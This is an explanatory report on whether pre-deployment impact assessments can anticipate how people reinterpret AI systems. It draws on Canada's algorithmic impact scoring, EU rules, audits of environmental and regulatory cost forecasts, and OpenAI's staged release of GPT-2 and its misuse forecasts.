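# Can impact assessments foresee how society will come to understand a deployed AI system?

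## What impact assessments do, and what it means for a system to be reinterpreted

An ex ante impact assessment is an organisation's documented judgment, made before a system goes into use, of how that system may affect people and institutions. Governments use these assessments to decide whether a department may automate a decision, and with what safeguards. AI companies use them to decide whether to release a model, and in what form. The assessor records what the system is for, who it could harm, how serious the harm would be and what the organisation will do about it. The term *ex ante*, Latin for "from before", distinguishes these assessments from evaluations made after the fact, which can measure outcomes.

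Some of those effects follow fairly directly from how the system works. If a lending model misjudges young applicants more often than old ones, a test on past applications can show it before the lender uses the model. Other effects depend on what people come to think the system is. Users may treat a work assistant as a friend. An office may treat a score as the decision itself when its designers meant it as one input among several. Reinterpretation happens when, after release, a group comes to see the system as something else, or as having a different purpose, and so uses it or responds to it differently. Assessors know how to test for error rates, but it is much less clear that they can foresee reinterpretation.

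### From environmental statements to algorithms

Impact assessments come from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1 January 1970, a federal agency must write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of a major action, such as a dam or a highway, before committing to it. The act governs only procedure, so an agency that has described the damage and the alternatives may still build the dam. Many other countries passed similar laws, and the European Community adopted a directive on the subject in 1985. Officials later applied the method to privacy and human rights, and people writing about AI then borrowed from the older fields. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) names environmental protection and human rights as fields where scholars looked for a model.

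Impact assessment spread from field to field as a way of turning possible harm into something an office can record. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) describe the "co-construction" of impacts. They treat an impact as a stand-in that assessors and the people around them settle on, which can differ greatly from the harm someone experiences. For example, decibels at a property line stand in for lost sleep. *Assembling Accountability* (Data & Society, 2021), by the same researchers, divides the assessment process into ten components and separates "impact" from "harms and redress". The distinction matters here because assessors have an agreed unit for noise but none for a change in what people think a chatbot is.

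### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire that federal departments fill in about their own systems. It has been mandatory since April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group. The requirement covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision with the potential to affect legal rights, privileges or interests.

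The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in the version of 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions carry up to 169 points: 55 for the data the system uses, 52 for its impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points, 10 of them for consultation. Officials add up the risk points to get the raw impact score, then deduct 15% from it if the mitigation points reach 80% of the maximum. They divide the result by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

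A real assessment shows how this works. In November 2025 Canada's immigration department published its assessment of a model for study permit extensions, which Immigration News Canada described in *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). The model is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests. It can find a routine applicant eligible. It cannot refuse anyone, and it passes every file it does not clear to an officer. Officers also check each applicant for security and criminality and take every final decision. The department reported a raw impact score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. Against the current maxima, the sum goes as follows:

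- Mitigation: 69 ÷ 77 = 89.6%, which is above 80%, so the deduction applies.
- Current score: 58 × 0.85 = 49.3.
- Share of the maximum: 49.3 ÷ 169 = 29.2%, which is Level II.

Without the deduction the share would have been 34.3%, which is also Level II, so the department's safeguards did not change the level. The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is just above a boundary. A raw score of 48, for example, is 28.4% (Level II) before the deduction and 24.1% (Level I) after it. A department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the deduction, and the remaining fifteen points do not increase it.

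The level determines what the department must do next. At Level II and above, it must publish an expert peer review, or a plain-language summary of one, before the system goes into production, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). The review needs at least one expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV. Reviewers start by checking the department's answers, which gives some protection against answers that make the system look better than it is.

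The 29.2% is a share of the available points, not an estimate of how likely harm is, so nothing that happens to study permit applicants could prove it right or wrong. Officials using the tool must also select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since it gives the department less credit, but for the risk questions it lowers the measured risk. Anything nobody can yet know about a system, including how people will understand it, therefore tends to add little or nothing to the score.

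### Rights, platforms and models

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers, the organisations that use AI, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system, meaning one for a purpose that the act lists as sensitive. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, lists these deployers as public bodies, private entities that deliver public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or insurance. As adopted in 2024, the article sets no score but requires the deployer to describe the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if a risk comes about.

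No deployer has yet had to do this. Article 27 was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for this class of high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. So there is not yet a body of Article 27 assessments to compare with outcomes. The duty survived the amendments, but EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, notes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that deployers may cross-refer to the data protection assessments they already write. It warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the exercise to data protection.

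A method hosted by the European Commission gives that worry some support. In May 2026 the Commission's research directorate issued Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), ethics advice for researchers who apply for EU money. The note states that it is not official EU guidance, though Mantelero describes its method as aligned with the AI Act. He argues that data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights in practice, as Rijo recounts in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026). His own method takes each right separately and rates the risk as low, medium, high or very high, by how probable and grave the harm is, how many people are exposed and how hard it is to reverse. The ratings are not added or averaged, so a grave effect on one right cannot disappear among low scores elsewhere, as it can in Canada's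 sum. One of his examples comes close to reinterpretation, because the harm arises from what a robot becomes to a child. He suggests that companion robots in schools could convey values to children, with effects on freedom of thought as well as on education.

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. It requires them to assess systemic risks every year, and also before they launch a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Chiara and Galli count this assessment, along with the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, among the EU's main instruments of this type. Its subjects include illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, the protection of minors, and mental well-being. On paper, this duty covers more of other people's behaviour than Article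 27 does, because the platform has to consider risks from how people use its service and from deliberate manipulation of it.

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, publish system cards, which report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. A card typically covers what the model can do in dangerous fields, how it responded when testers tried to provoke harmful output (a practice known as red teaming), and what the company did about the results. Developers began publishing these cards voluntarily. A Canadian department can assess a model knowing that it will sort study permit files, but a company that releases a general-purpose model has no comparable setting to assess. Its customers decide afterwards what to use the model for, so much of what an assessor would want to know does not exist when the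 card comes out.

### What the bicycle meant, and to whom

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists of technology Pinch and Bijker used the term "interpretative flexibility" for the idea that one artefact can mean different things to different groups, and that its design does not fix a single use. Their example was the bicycle. In their approach, a social group is relevant if its members attach a shared meaning to the object. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists several such groups for the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, including its producers, the young athletic men who rode it, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists". The young men saw it as a sport whose speed and danger were part of the appeal, while many women and older men saw it as something they could not safely ride.

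The air tyre is the more useful part of the story for an assessor. It was first meant to reduce vibration on bicycles with low wheels. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, records that some people saw it as an ugly thing that made the wheels slip sideways, and others as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker relate that spectators laughed when the tyre first appeared on the racing track, and stopped laughing when they saw how fast it was. The tyre had not changed, but sporting cyclists had come to see it as the answer to a problem it was not built to solve, and their approval helped it to spread. According to Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993), the bicycle had settled after nineteen years into low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres, and the groups that mattered most in getting it there were women, elderly men and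 racing cyclists.

Suppose a careful official had assessed the air tyre before it went on sale. The official could have tested its comfort and braking, and would probably have found that it tended to slip. The official could also have measured its speed, if anyone had thought of doing so. But to foresee that racing cyclists would adopt the tyre, and that the low-wheeled bicycle would then become popular with riders who did not race, the official would have needed to know which problems each group would see the tyre as solving, and people learned that from track racing.

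The theory needs adjusting before it applies to AI. Pinch and Bijker were explaining how a design comes into being, and the flexible period they described ends in closure, when the groups converge on one meaning. Reinterpretation, as this report uses the term, starts after release, often with a product that its maker regards as finished. Closure may also be less final than the example of the bicycle suggests. The mountain bike, which Rosen studied, grew out of riders taking old, heavy bicycles down hillsides in the 1970s, long after the bicycle's design had settled. A developer can change a language model from one week to the next, which gives users regular occasions to revise their view of it.

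Four groups reinterpret AI systems, and their differences affect what an assessor could hope to know. Users, the people who operate the system themselves, mostly do it privately and gradually. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot for recipes and ends up confiding in it tells nobody about the change and may not notice it. The evidence appears in conversation logs and, eventually, in surveys. Institutions, such as agencies, employers and courts, reinterpret a system by building it into their procedures. When a manager decides that staff must justify any departure from the system's score, the score becomes a rule that binds people who had no say in the matter.

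The public includes people who never use the system, just as the anti-cyclists never rode. Voters, journalists and litigants respond to what they think a system stands for, such as surveillance, and they can end a project even when its software does exactly what its designers intended. Adversaries look for uses that the maker wants to prevent, or for ways to break the system. They share what they find and adapt to each safeguard. They are still the easiest of the four groups to imitate in advance, because a company can hire skilled people to attack its model for a few weeks. It has no similar way to reproduce the attachment people form to a model over a year, or the suspicion that develops across a city.

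### Where Canada's questions touch on this

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions, which can be checked for the four groups. One question addresses adversaries directly, requiring officials to state whether the system could be at heightened risk of exploitation by malicious actors, for example for fraud. Another covers the public, through whether the project lies in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. The consultation section also covers the public, since the department records there whether the people it consulted raised concerns about matters such as fairness, privacy or surveillance.

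Several questions partly cover institutions. Officials describe the information a decision-maker needs to interpret the system's output. They also report whether the part of the organisation that uses the system developed it, whether they log staff overrides, and whether staff are trained on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. One open-ended question covers changes of purpose, and in it the department describes how it will confine the system to the client needs it has identified.

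An older assessment gives an idea of how departments handle that last question. In PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Canada's procurement department used an earlier version of the tool to assess a prototype AI assistant for staff who work through a backlog of pay cases. Officials said they would select cases by type and age and would monitor how staff interact with them. These measures limit what goes into the assistant but don't address how pay staff will come to understand its recommendations. The answer carried no points, while a "yes" on public scrutiny added three to a raw score of 54.

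The questionnaire covers some of the conditions in which reinterpretation happens. But no question requires officials to say how a group's understanding of the system may change once it is running, or what effects that change would have, and they have nowhere to record that staff or applicants may come to understand it differently. The closest questions are about whether the algorithm will continue to learn and evolve as it is used, and whether anyone monitors those changes.

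The Secretariat tells departments that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate during the development of a system", and requires them to review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. If officers begin to interpret the same output differently, the functionality and scope stay the same, so only the scheduled review could catch the change. The form does not direct reviewers to check for it, so they would have to look for it on their own initiative.

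### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, society can still control a technology but does not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

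The dilemma is partly about information and partly about power. For AI systems, much of the missing information is about how people will reinterpret them. More testing before release can reveal unknown properties of the model, but it helps much less in predicting the reactions of people who have not encountered it yet. Control also gets harder as an interpretation settles. Once an agency has trained its staff around a score, or a million people rely on a chatbot for company, the developer or the agency can still change the software, but doing so takes something away from people who have arranged their work or their lives around it. A company that has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, has given up even the ability to make that change, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

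Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his proposals for dealing with it. He wanted people to make decisions they could easily correct once they found an error, and to keep several technical options open so that society would not depend on one. Staged releases and duties to monitor a system after launch come from the same idea. Genus and Stirling also read Collingridge as leaving some room for foresight. A decision-maker who lacks knowledge of a particular technology may still know something about a class of similar decisions, and that can be enough to avoid the big mistakes. An assessor can ask how forecasts for similar decisions have usually turned out.

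### Five checks

Asking the same five questions of each forecast makes it easier to compare forecasts as different as a dam's environmental statement and a chatbot's system card. The questions below were written for this comparison. No law or standard contains them, and a different set would be defensible.

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Scope | Did the assessment cover the system that people actually encountered? |
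| Harm | Did it name the harm that occurred? |
| Path | Did it say who would come to use or see the system in the way that led to the harm? |
| Size | Did it give a likelihood or a magnitude that someone could test? |
| Decision | Did it change what the organisation did? |

They are separate because an assessment can do well on one and badly on the next. An assessor who writes "Users may over-rely on the system" has named a harm, but the statement would be true of almost any product. To do well on path, the assessor also has to say which users would over-rely on the system and how they would come to do so. An assessment can also get scope, harm and path right without anyone acting on it.

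The study permit model shows what impact assessments examine, though it is too recent to have a track record. Its assessment clearly covers every application for an extension from inside Canada and excludes new applications from abroad. The department considered whether the model could produce unfair differences between groups, and whether officers might trust its approvals and stop checking applications themselves. It identified how the second problem could arise and tried to prevent it by not telling officers what rules the model uses or what its analysis found.

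The opposite could also happen. An officer who has to assess a file's eligibility by hand can infer that the model did not clear it, and could come to hold that against the applicant. Immigration News Canada says a mistake by the model would probably cause a delay rather than an unjust refusal, which is true as long as officers treat an uncleared file as merely unprocessed. There is no evidence that they treat it any other way. If they did, the department might notice, because it plans to compare the model's findings with human decisions and check error rates between groups.

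The Level II rating does not commit the department to any claim about the size of the impact that events could contradict, though error rates would, once there are any. It is hardest for an outsider to check whether the assessment changed a decision. Keeping the rules from officers was a design choice, but the published form does not show whether the assessment prompted that choice or recorded it afterwards. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again just before production, and comparing the two versions would help settle this. The Secretariat requires them to publish the later one.

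If an assessor gives a harm a one in ten chance and it happens, that does not prove the assessor wrong. A single case can seldom show whether the estimate was good. Testing such estimates takes many forecasts of the same type and measurements of what happened. Environmental assessment has by far the longest record of such forecasts and measurements.

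## How environmental and regulatory forecasts compared with outcomes

In the ten years after the National Environmental Policy Act took effect, 75 US federal agencies wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements. Very few people went back to check the forecasts in them. An auditor must wait until the agency has built the project and the effects have appeared, then find someone who measured them. Paul Culhane gives these totals in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the proceedings of a conference in Banff. He carried out one of the first large audits.

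### Twenty-nine American projects

Culhane's team drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 of them for fieldwork. It chose them in ten clusters to limit travel costs and preferred projects old enough to have five years of data. The projects included dams, harbours, highways, nuclear plants and housing estates. The team counted any passage about a project's future consequences as a forecast and found 1,105. It then looked for evidence on 239 of the predicted effects in agency records and 120 interviews.

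Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts contained a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. In 87%, readers had to infer the likelihood from words like "will" and "could". Only 14% had none of the weaknesses the team checked for, such as a missing unit of measurement or an unclear direction.

Vague forecasts hampered the audit. For the Shepard Park housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, the federal housing department wrote that the schools had enough capacity for the children who would move in. The local school had about 300 pupils, down from almost 600 seven years earlier, so enrolment could have fallen or doubled without contradicting the forecast.

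Culhane had planned to fit one statistical model to the trends before and after every project, but the forecasts and data were too varied, so his team rated each case separately. Evaluators marked a forecast down only if they could show it was inaccurate, which favored the forecasters. The table below groups the ratings by type of effect.

| Forecast compared with outcome | Physical | Biological | Economic | Social | All |
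|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, or arguably accurate | 20 | 8 | 10 | 31 | 69 |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 12 | 9 | 15 | 28 | 64 |
| No effect, as forecast; or obvious; or not yet due | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Partly wrong, for example in size | 10 | 10 | 29 | 16 | 65 |
| Clearly wrong, or a harm missed or badly understated | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 33 | 65 | 88 | 239 |

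Culhane deliberately called the forecasts "not inaccurate" rather than accurate. Few were clearly wrong, but only 29% were close to the outcome, and another 27% counted as not inaccurate because no outcome could have contradicted them.

Social forecasts had the best average score, partly because almost a third of them were vague ones that still earned a fairly high rating. Excluding those vague forecasts, agencies' forecasts were close for 52% of social effects, 49% of physical ones, 33% of biological ones and 20% of economic ones. The social effects included vibration from blasting, school enrolment and the safety of a firing range, none of which depends on people changing their minds about what the project is.

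Economic forecasts depend more on what other people decide to do. The US Army Corps of Engineers deepened a shipping channel near Boston so that fewer, larger tankers could carry the same tonnage. Before the work began, 30 to 50 ships with a draught of 30 feet or more came in each year. The work finished in 1977, and from 1978 to 1981 there were 15 to 25 a year. The main customer for the large tankers, a power station, had closed at about the time the work finished, so the Corps was wrong about who would use the channel, though it was right about the channel itself. Other people's decisions may not fully explain the poor economic scores, because agencies also have a reason to exaggerate the benefits of their own projects. The average scores for the four types also differed by less than the spread between individual cases.

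A safety forecast failed for a similar reason. The housing department wrote in 1977 that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a police and prison firing range beside a new estate in Virginia. In 1983 a visiting group of military police shot so badly that a few dozen bullets landed among the houses and gardens.

The interviews identified only three effects that agencies had not anticipated at all, and the team found five more that agencies had badly understated. Agencies missed so few partly because their 29 statements covered 188 types of effect. The count also depends on what the interviewees had noticed. The one harmful surprise, toxic material stirred up by dredging in Tacoma harbour, was discovered only because later studies showed that the sediment was poisonous.

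### Forecasts that nobody can score

At the same conference, Peter Duinker argued that a forecast is better "quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable". Later forecasters can compare a wrong number with the outcome and learn from the error. Culhane disagreed, writing that Congress set up the process to get agencies to think about consequences and let outsiders examine their plans, not to give evaluators tidy data. He thought the school forecast was sensible even though an auditor could not test it.

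Both arguments are sound, but they are about different uses of a forecast. A vague warning can still lead an agency to change a project. Agencies generally kept the promises to reduce harm that they made in their statements, and for 22 of the 35 promises that Culhane's team checked, what the agency did was close to what it had promised. But a vague warning cannot show how well the agency foresaw the harm, because the same words would fit a small effect or a disastrous one. Testing how far ahead assessors can see requires the type of forecast that Duinker wanted.

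Assessors also have reasons to stay vague. In a chapter of *Environmental Methods Review* (1998), edited by Porter and Fittipaldi, Ralf Buckley, an Australian specialist in environmental management, wrote that the developer usually hires the consultant who writes the statement. For the developer, a good statement is one that "gets the project approved quickly with minimum cost and forward commitment". A precise forecast is a forward commitment, since someone can later hold the developer to it. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports that assessors often leave out how unsure they are, perhaps because they want to look confident and avoid challenge.

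### Later audits

Buckley's 1991 national audit of Australian environmental impact statements measured the accuracy of only those predictions that were quantified, critical and testable. Their accuracy averaged 44%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This figure measures how close the predicted values came to the actual ones on average, not the share of predictions that were right. Accuracy averaged 33% where the effect was worse than predicted and 53% where it was as bad as predicted or milder. Part of this gap arises because the second group includes any predictions that were exactly right.

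British planners' forecasts look better, but many could not be tested. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions for 28 projects and could test 488 of them (56%). Of those 488, 79% were accurate or nearly accurate, which amounts to fewer than half of all the predictions. The other 377 could not be tested, mainly because of missing data, vague wording or the timing of the predicted effect. The study found only six effects that nobody had predicted.

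Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, listed the 75 effects that six projects in Western Australia actually had, then looked for each one in the assessments. Assessors had predicted 57% of them accurately and 29% inaccurately, and 14% were unexpected. Starting from the effects tests foresight better than starting from a list of predictions, because an assessor can score well on such a list by getting many small effects right while missing a large one.

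Sources still disagree about how many effects assessments fail to predict. In the 1998 chapter, Buckley reported on 23 Australian mining projects chosen jointly by industry representatives and environmental groups, and found that many of the effects had not been predicted. Those groups may have picked projects that had caused trouble. EIANZ, writing about assessment of environmental and social change in general, concludes from a handful of follow-up studies that assessors rarely miss an effect altogether but often get its size wrong.

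Wrong forecasts did less damage where someone monitored the effects. In one of Morrison-Saunders's cases, assessors expected lampreys, which swim upstream to spawn, to get past a new dam by crossing the land beside it, but the wall and the landscaping around it stopped them. When managers saw this, they smoothed the corners of the wall, filled its cracks and put up mesh to guide the fish. Later monitoring showed that the changes worked. Across the six projects, 31 effects needed a response, and managers dealt with 28 of them, including 18 that assessors had mispredicted or missed.

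### Forecasts of what regulations would cost

The cost of a regulation depends on how firms comply, so cost forecasts are a closer test of how well officials anticipate other people's behaviour. US agencies must estimate the cost of every major rule before issuing it. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such estimates with later studies of 28 environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of 3.

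In a 1999 working paper that covered 25 of these comparisons, the same researchers counted an estimate as accurate if the later figure fell within the estimate's stated error range or within 25% of the estimate. They also separated the cost of each unit of pollution reduction from the amount of pollution a rule removed. A rule's total cost can be lower than the agency expected because each unit was cheaper or because firms cut less pollution.

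| What the agency estimated, 25 rules | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution reduction | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Agencies often overestimated unit costs because they assumed that firms would comply using methods the agencies already knew. They had some reason to do this, since a regulator may have to show that at least one workable method already exists. Firms then found cheaper methods. When the US limited sulphur dioxide from power stations, forecasters assumed that scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, would remove 80% to 85% of the sulphur dioxide, but they removed about 95%. Forecasters also thought that older boilers could take a mix with 5% low-sulphur coal, but operators found that some could take 40%.

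In the early 1970s, officials estimated that a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit came in, farmers took steps to reduce its effect on their herds and had to destroy three animals. The officials had in effect assumed that farmers would carry on as before and accept the loss.

Firms did not always adapt as regulators hoped. When the US workplace safety agency limited lead exposure, it expected smelters to install equipment to clean the air. Most firms gave their workers protective gear instead, and the air in the plants was still heavily contaminated several years later. The agency's rule for coke ovens cost much less than forecast, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. Lower costs in these cases should not count as good news, because people also got less protection.

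Harrington and colleagues also give explanations unrelated to adaptation. Some agencies estimated the highest possible cost instead of the most likely one. Others softened a rule late in the process and probably did not update the estimate. For sulphur dioxide, forecasters missed about two million tons of reductions that had causes outside the rule, including railway deregulation.

Agencies seem more likely to overestimate a rule's costs when firms can choose how to comply. Eight of the 25 rules relied on economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let each firm decide how to cut pollution and by how much. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of them. For ordinary rules from the two main federal agencies, estimates of unit costs were too low about as often as too high. But the sample is not random, because the researchers could use only rules that someone had already studied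 after they took effect. They suggest that economists, who do most of these studies, are particularly interested in incentive schemes, so such rules may be overrepresented.

More recent work has not settled how large the bias is. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, examined studies of 13 environmental rules and found that only a few were informative about total costs and that all had limited data. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), a US Environmental Protection Agency working paper, reports that the most widely credited explanation for the bias is still innovation that regulators failed to allow for.

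### What carries over to AI

The problem of vague forecasts carries over almost completely to AI, because it comes from how assessors write and who pays them. An AI developer reports on its own product in a system card, much as a mine developer commissions the impact statement for its own mine. If a company warns that users "may come to rely" on a chatbot, the warning will be true whether a few hundred people do or ten million do. Under the five checks, the company has named the harm but has not given a size that anyone could test.

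The hit rates for physical effects apply much less to forecasts of how people will understand an AI system. Culhane's team confirmed a forecast that the water behind an Ohio dam would separate in summer into a warm upper layer and a lower one without oxygen. This happened regardless of what people thought of the dam, and engineers could draw on what they knew of other lakes. Changes in how people understand a technology don't follow such regular patterns, so the 79% hit rate for British planning projects is weak evidence of how well an AI company could predict what people will take its model to be.

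The tanker channel, the cattle and the lead smelters are closer to AI, because in each case the outcome depended on decisions that the forecaster did not control. The comparison is still imperfect, because farmers and smelter owners understood the rule they were responding to and shared an obvious aim, to comply, or appear to comply, as cheaply as they could. An analyst who knew this could have guessed that costs would be lower than an estimate based on existing methods. Chatbot users have no such common aim. A lonely user, a busy caseworker and a fraudster will all depart from what the developer expected, in different ways.

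Regulatory cost forecasts were often too pessimistic, but AI forecasts will not necessarily err in the same direction. Firms that adapted to the sulphur dioxide rules reduced the predicted costs, whereas adversaries who adapt to an AI safeguard increase the harm. A forecaster who assumes that people's behaviour will not change is likely to be wrong in both cases, but must know who is adapting, and why, to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

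## OpenAI's forecasts of language-model misuse, from GPT-2 onwards

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version because adversaries might misuse it. The record is unusually good because OpenAI wrote down the misuses it feared, published what it measured over the next nine months, and has since reported what people did with GPT-2's successors.

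GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and it can write whole paragraphs by doing this repeatedly. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. About half its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in those pages, such as Brexit. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It also allows for "other applications we can't yet anticipate". It does not estimate how likely or how widespread any of the four would be. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment,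 admitted that it might be wrong, and accepted that some researchers could build and publish a copy. It hoped to gain time for a discussion and promised to return to the subject in six months.

### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced the refusal with a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and deciding after each whether to go on. It also gave four research institutions access to the larger versions under agreements that restricted their use.

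| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI gave as grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of similar ability |
| August | 774 million | Useful applications, little sign of misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its stories barely more credible than those of the previous version; still no strong evidence of misuse |

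Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report what OpenAI and its partners measured between these steps. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and her collaborator Miles McCain tested whether readers believed the model's news stories. In their early work, a person selected the best samples, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

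In a follow-up study, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions of GPT-2, without human curation. Each story began from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the versions averaged 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI treated that as a reason to release the full model.

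One story described the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. At least one reader noticed this, but many who spotted errors explained them away, and nobody suggested that a machine had written the text. The survey is good evidence that GPT-2 could produce passable fake news, but its ratings don't measure whether propagandists would bother to use it or whether readers would act on what they read.

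Tests of detection software were less reassuring than they seemed. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, on a test in which half the passages came from the model. On a real platform, people write most posts. If a platform checked a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector was wrong about 5% of each type, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts. It would also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 that people wrote, so about five in six of its flags would be mistaken. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, fewer than one flag in ten would be wrong in this example. Text from larger versions of the model was also harder to detect. A simple detector was right about 88% of the time on text from the smallest version, but only about 74% on text from the largest.

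Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that GPT-2 could be adapted to produce propaganda for each of four extremist ideologies. With this evidence that misuse was possible, OpenAI looked for signs that anyone intended it. It sorted potential abusers into three tiers: people with few skills, people able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. It watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising harassment, and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people who understood little about the technology, but no working tools. The talk had declined by mid-May.

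Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the lower tiers of malicious actors were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They were cautious about the top tier, which does not plan its operations on public forums, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. A few months with little sign of misuse was weak evidence about the lower tiers too, because they noted that building such tools into a working operation is slow, and OpenAI left only about three months between the third release and the last.

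The same report contains a forecast that has held up better than the list of four. Producing convincing text in bulk still took skill and supervision in 2019, but the report predicted that someone would eventually offer an easy public interface, which would enable unskilled people to do harm. OpenAI itself later offered the best-known interface of this kind. The report called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict.

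### How others read the refusal

Readers of the February announcement disagreed, largely by profession, about what the refusal meant. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw it as a deliberate attempt to create hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it as an effort to set norms for publishing risky work. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, founder of the Keras programming library, was among those who called it a publicity stunt.

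OpenAI's handling of the press added to the suspicion that it was seeking publicity. Journalists had seen results from the large model under embargo, and The Next Web quoted Matt Gardner, a researcher in the field, complaining that no researcher he knew of had seen the model itself. EFF, a digital rights group, thought the release strategy "could have been much better" and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI's motive is hard to settle on this evidence, because a laboratory would have briefed reporters first whether it wanted fame or wanted newspapers to carry a warning. In OpenAI's favour, it stated its doubts at the start and then spent nine months publishing research that others could use against it.

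In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019), who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, agreed with his colleagues that GPT-2 was not a great technical leap. But every layperson he had spoken to was astonished by it, and he thought the public's surprise mattered more than the novelty of the algorithm. He estimated that building a copy would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government could afford but small organisations that might defend against the model could not. He was sure that people would use GPT-2 maliciously, but did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

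The case for withholding GPT-2 soon weakened as others reproduced it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and others. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, published a copy. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

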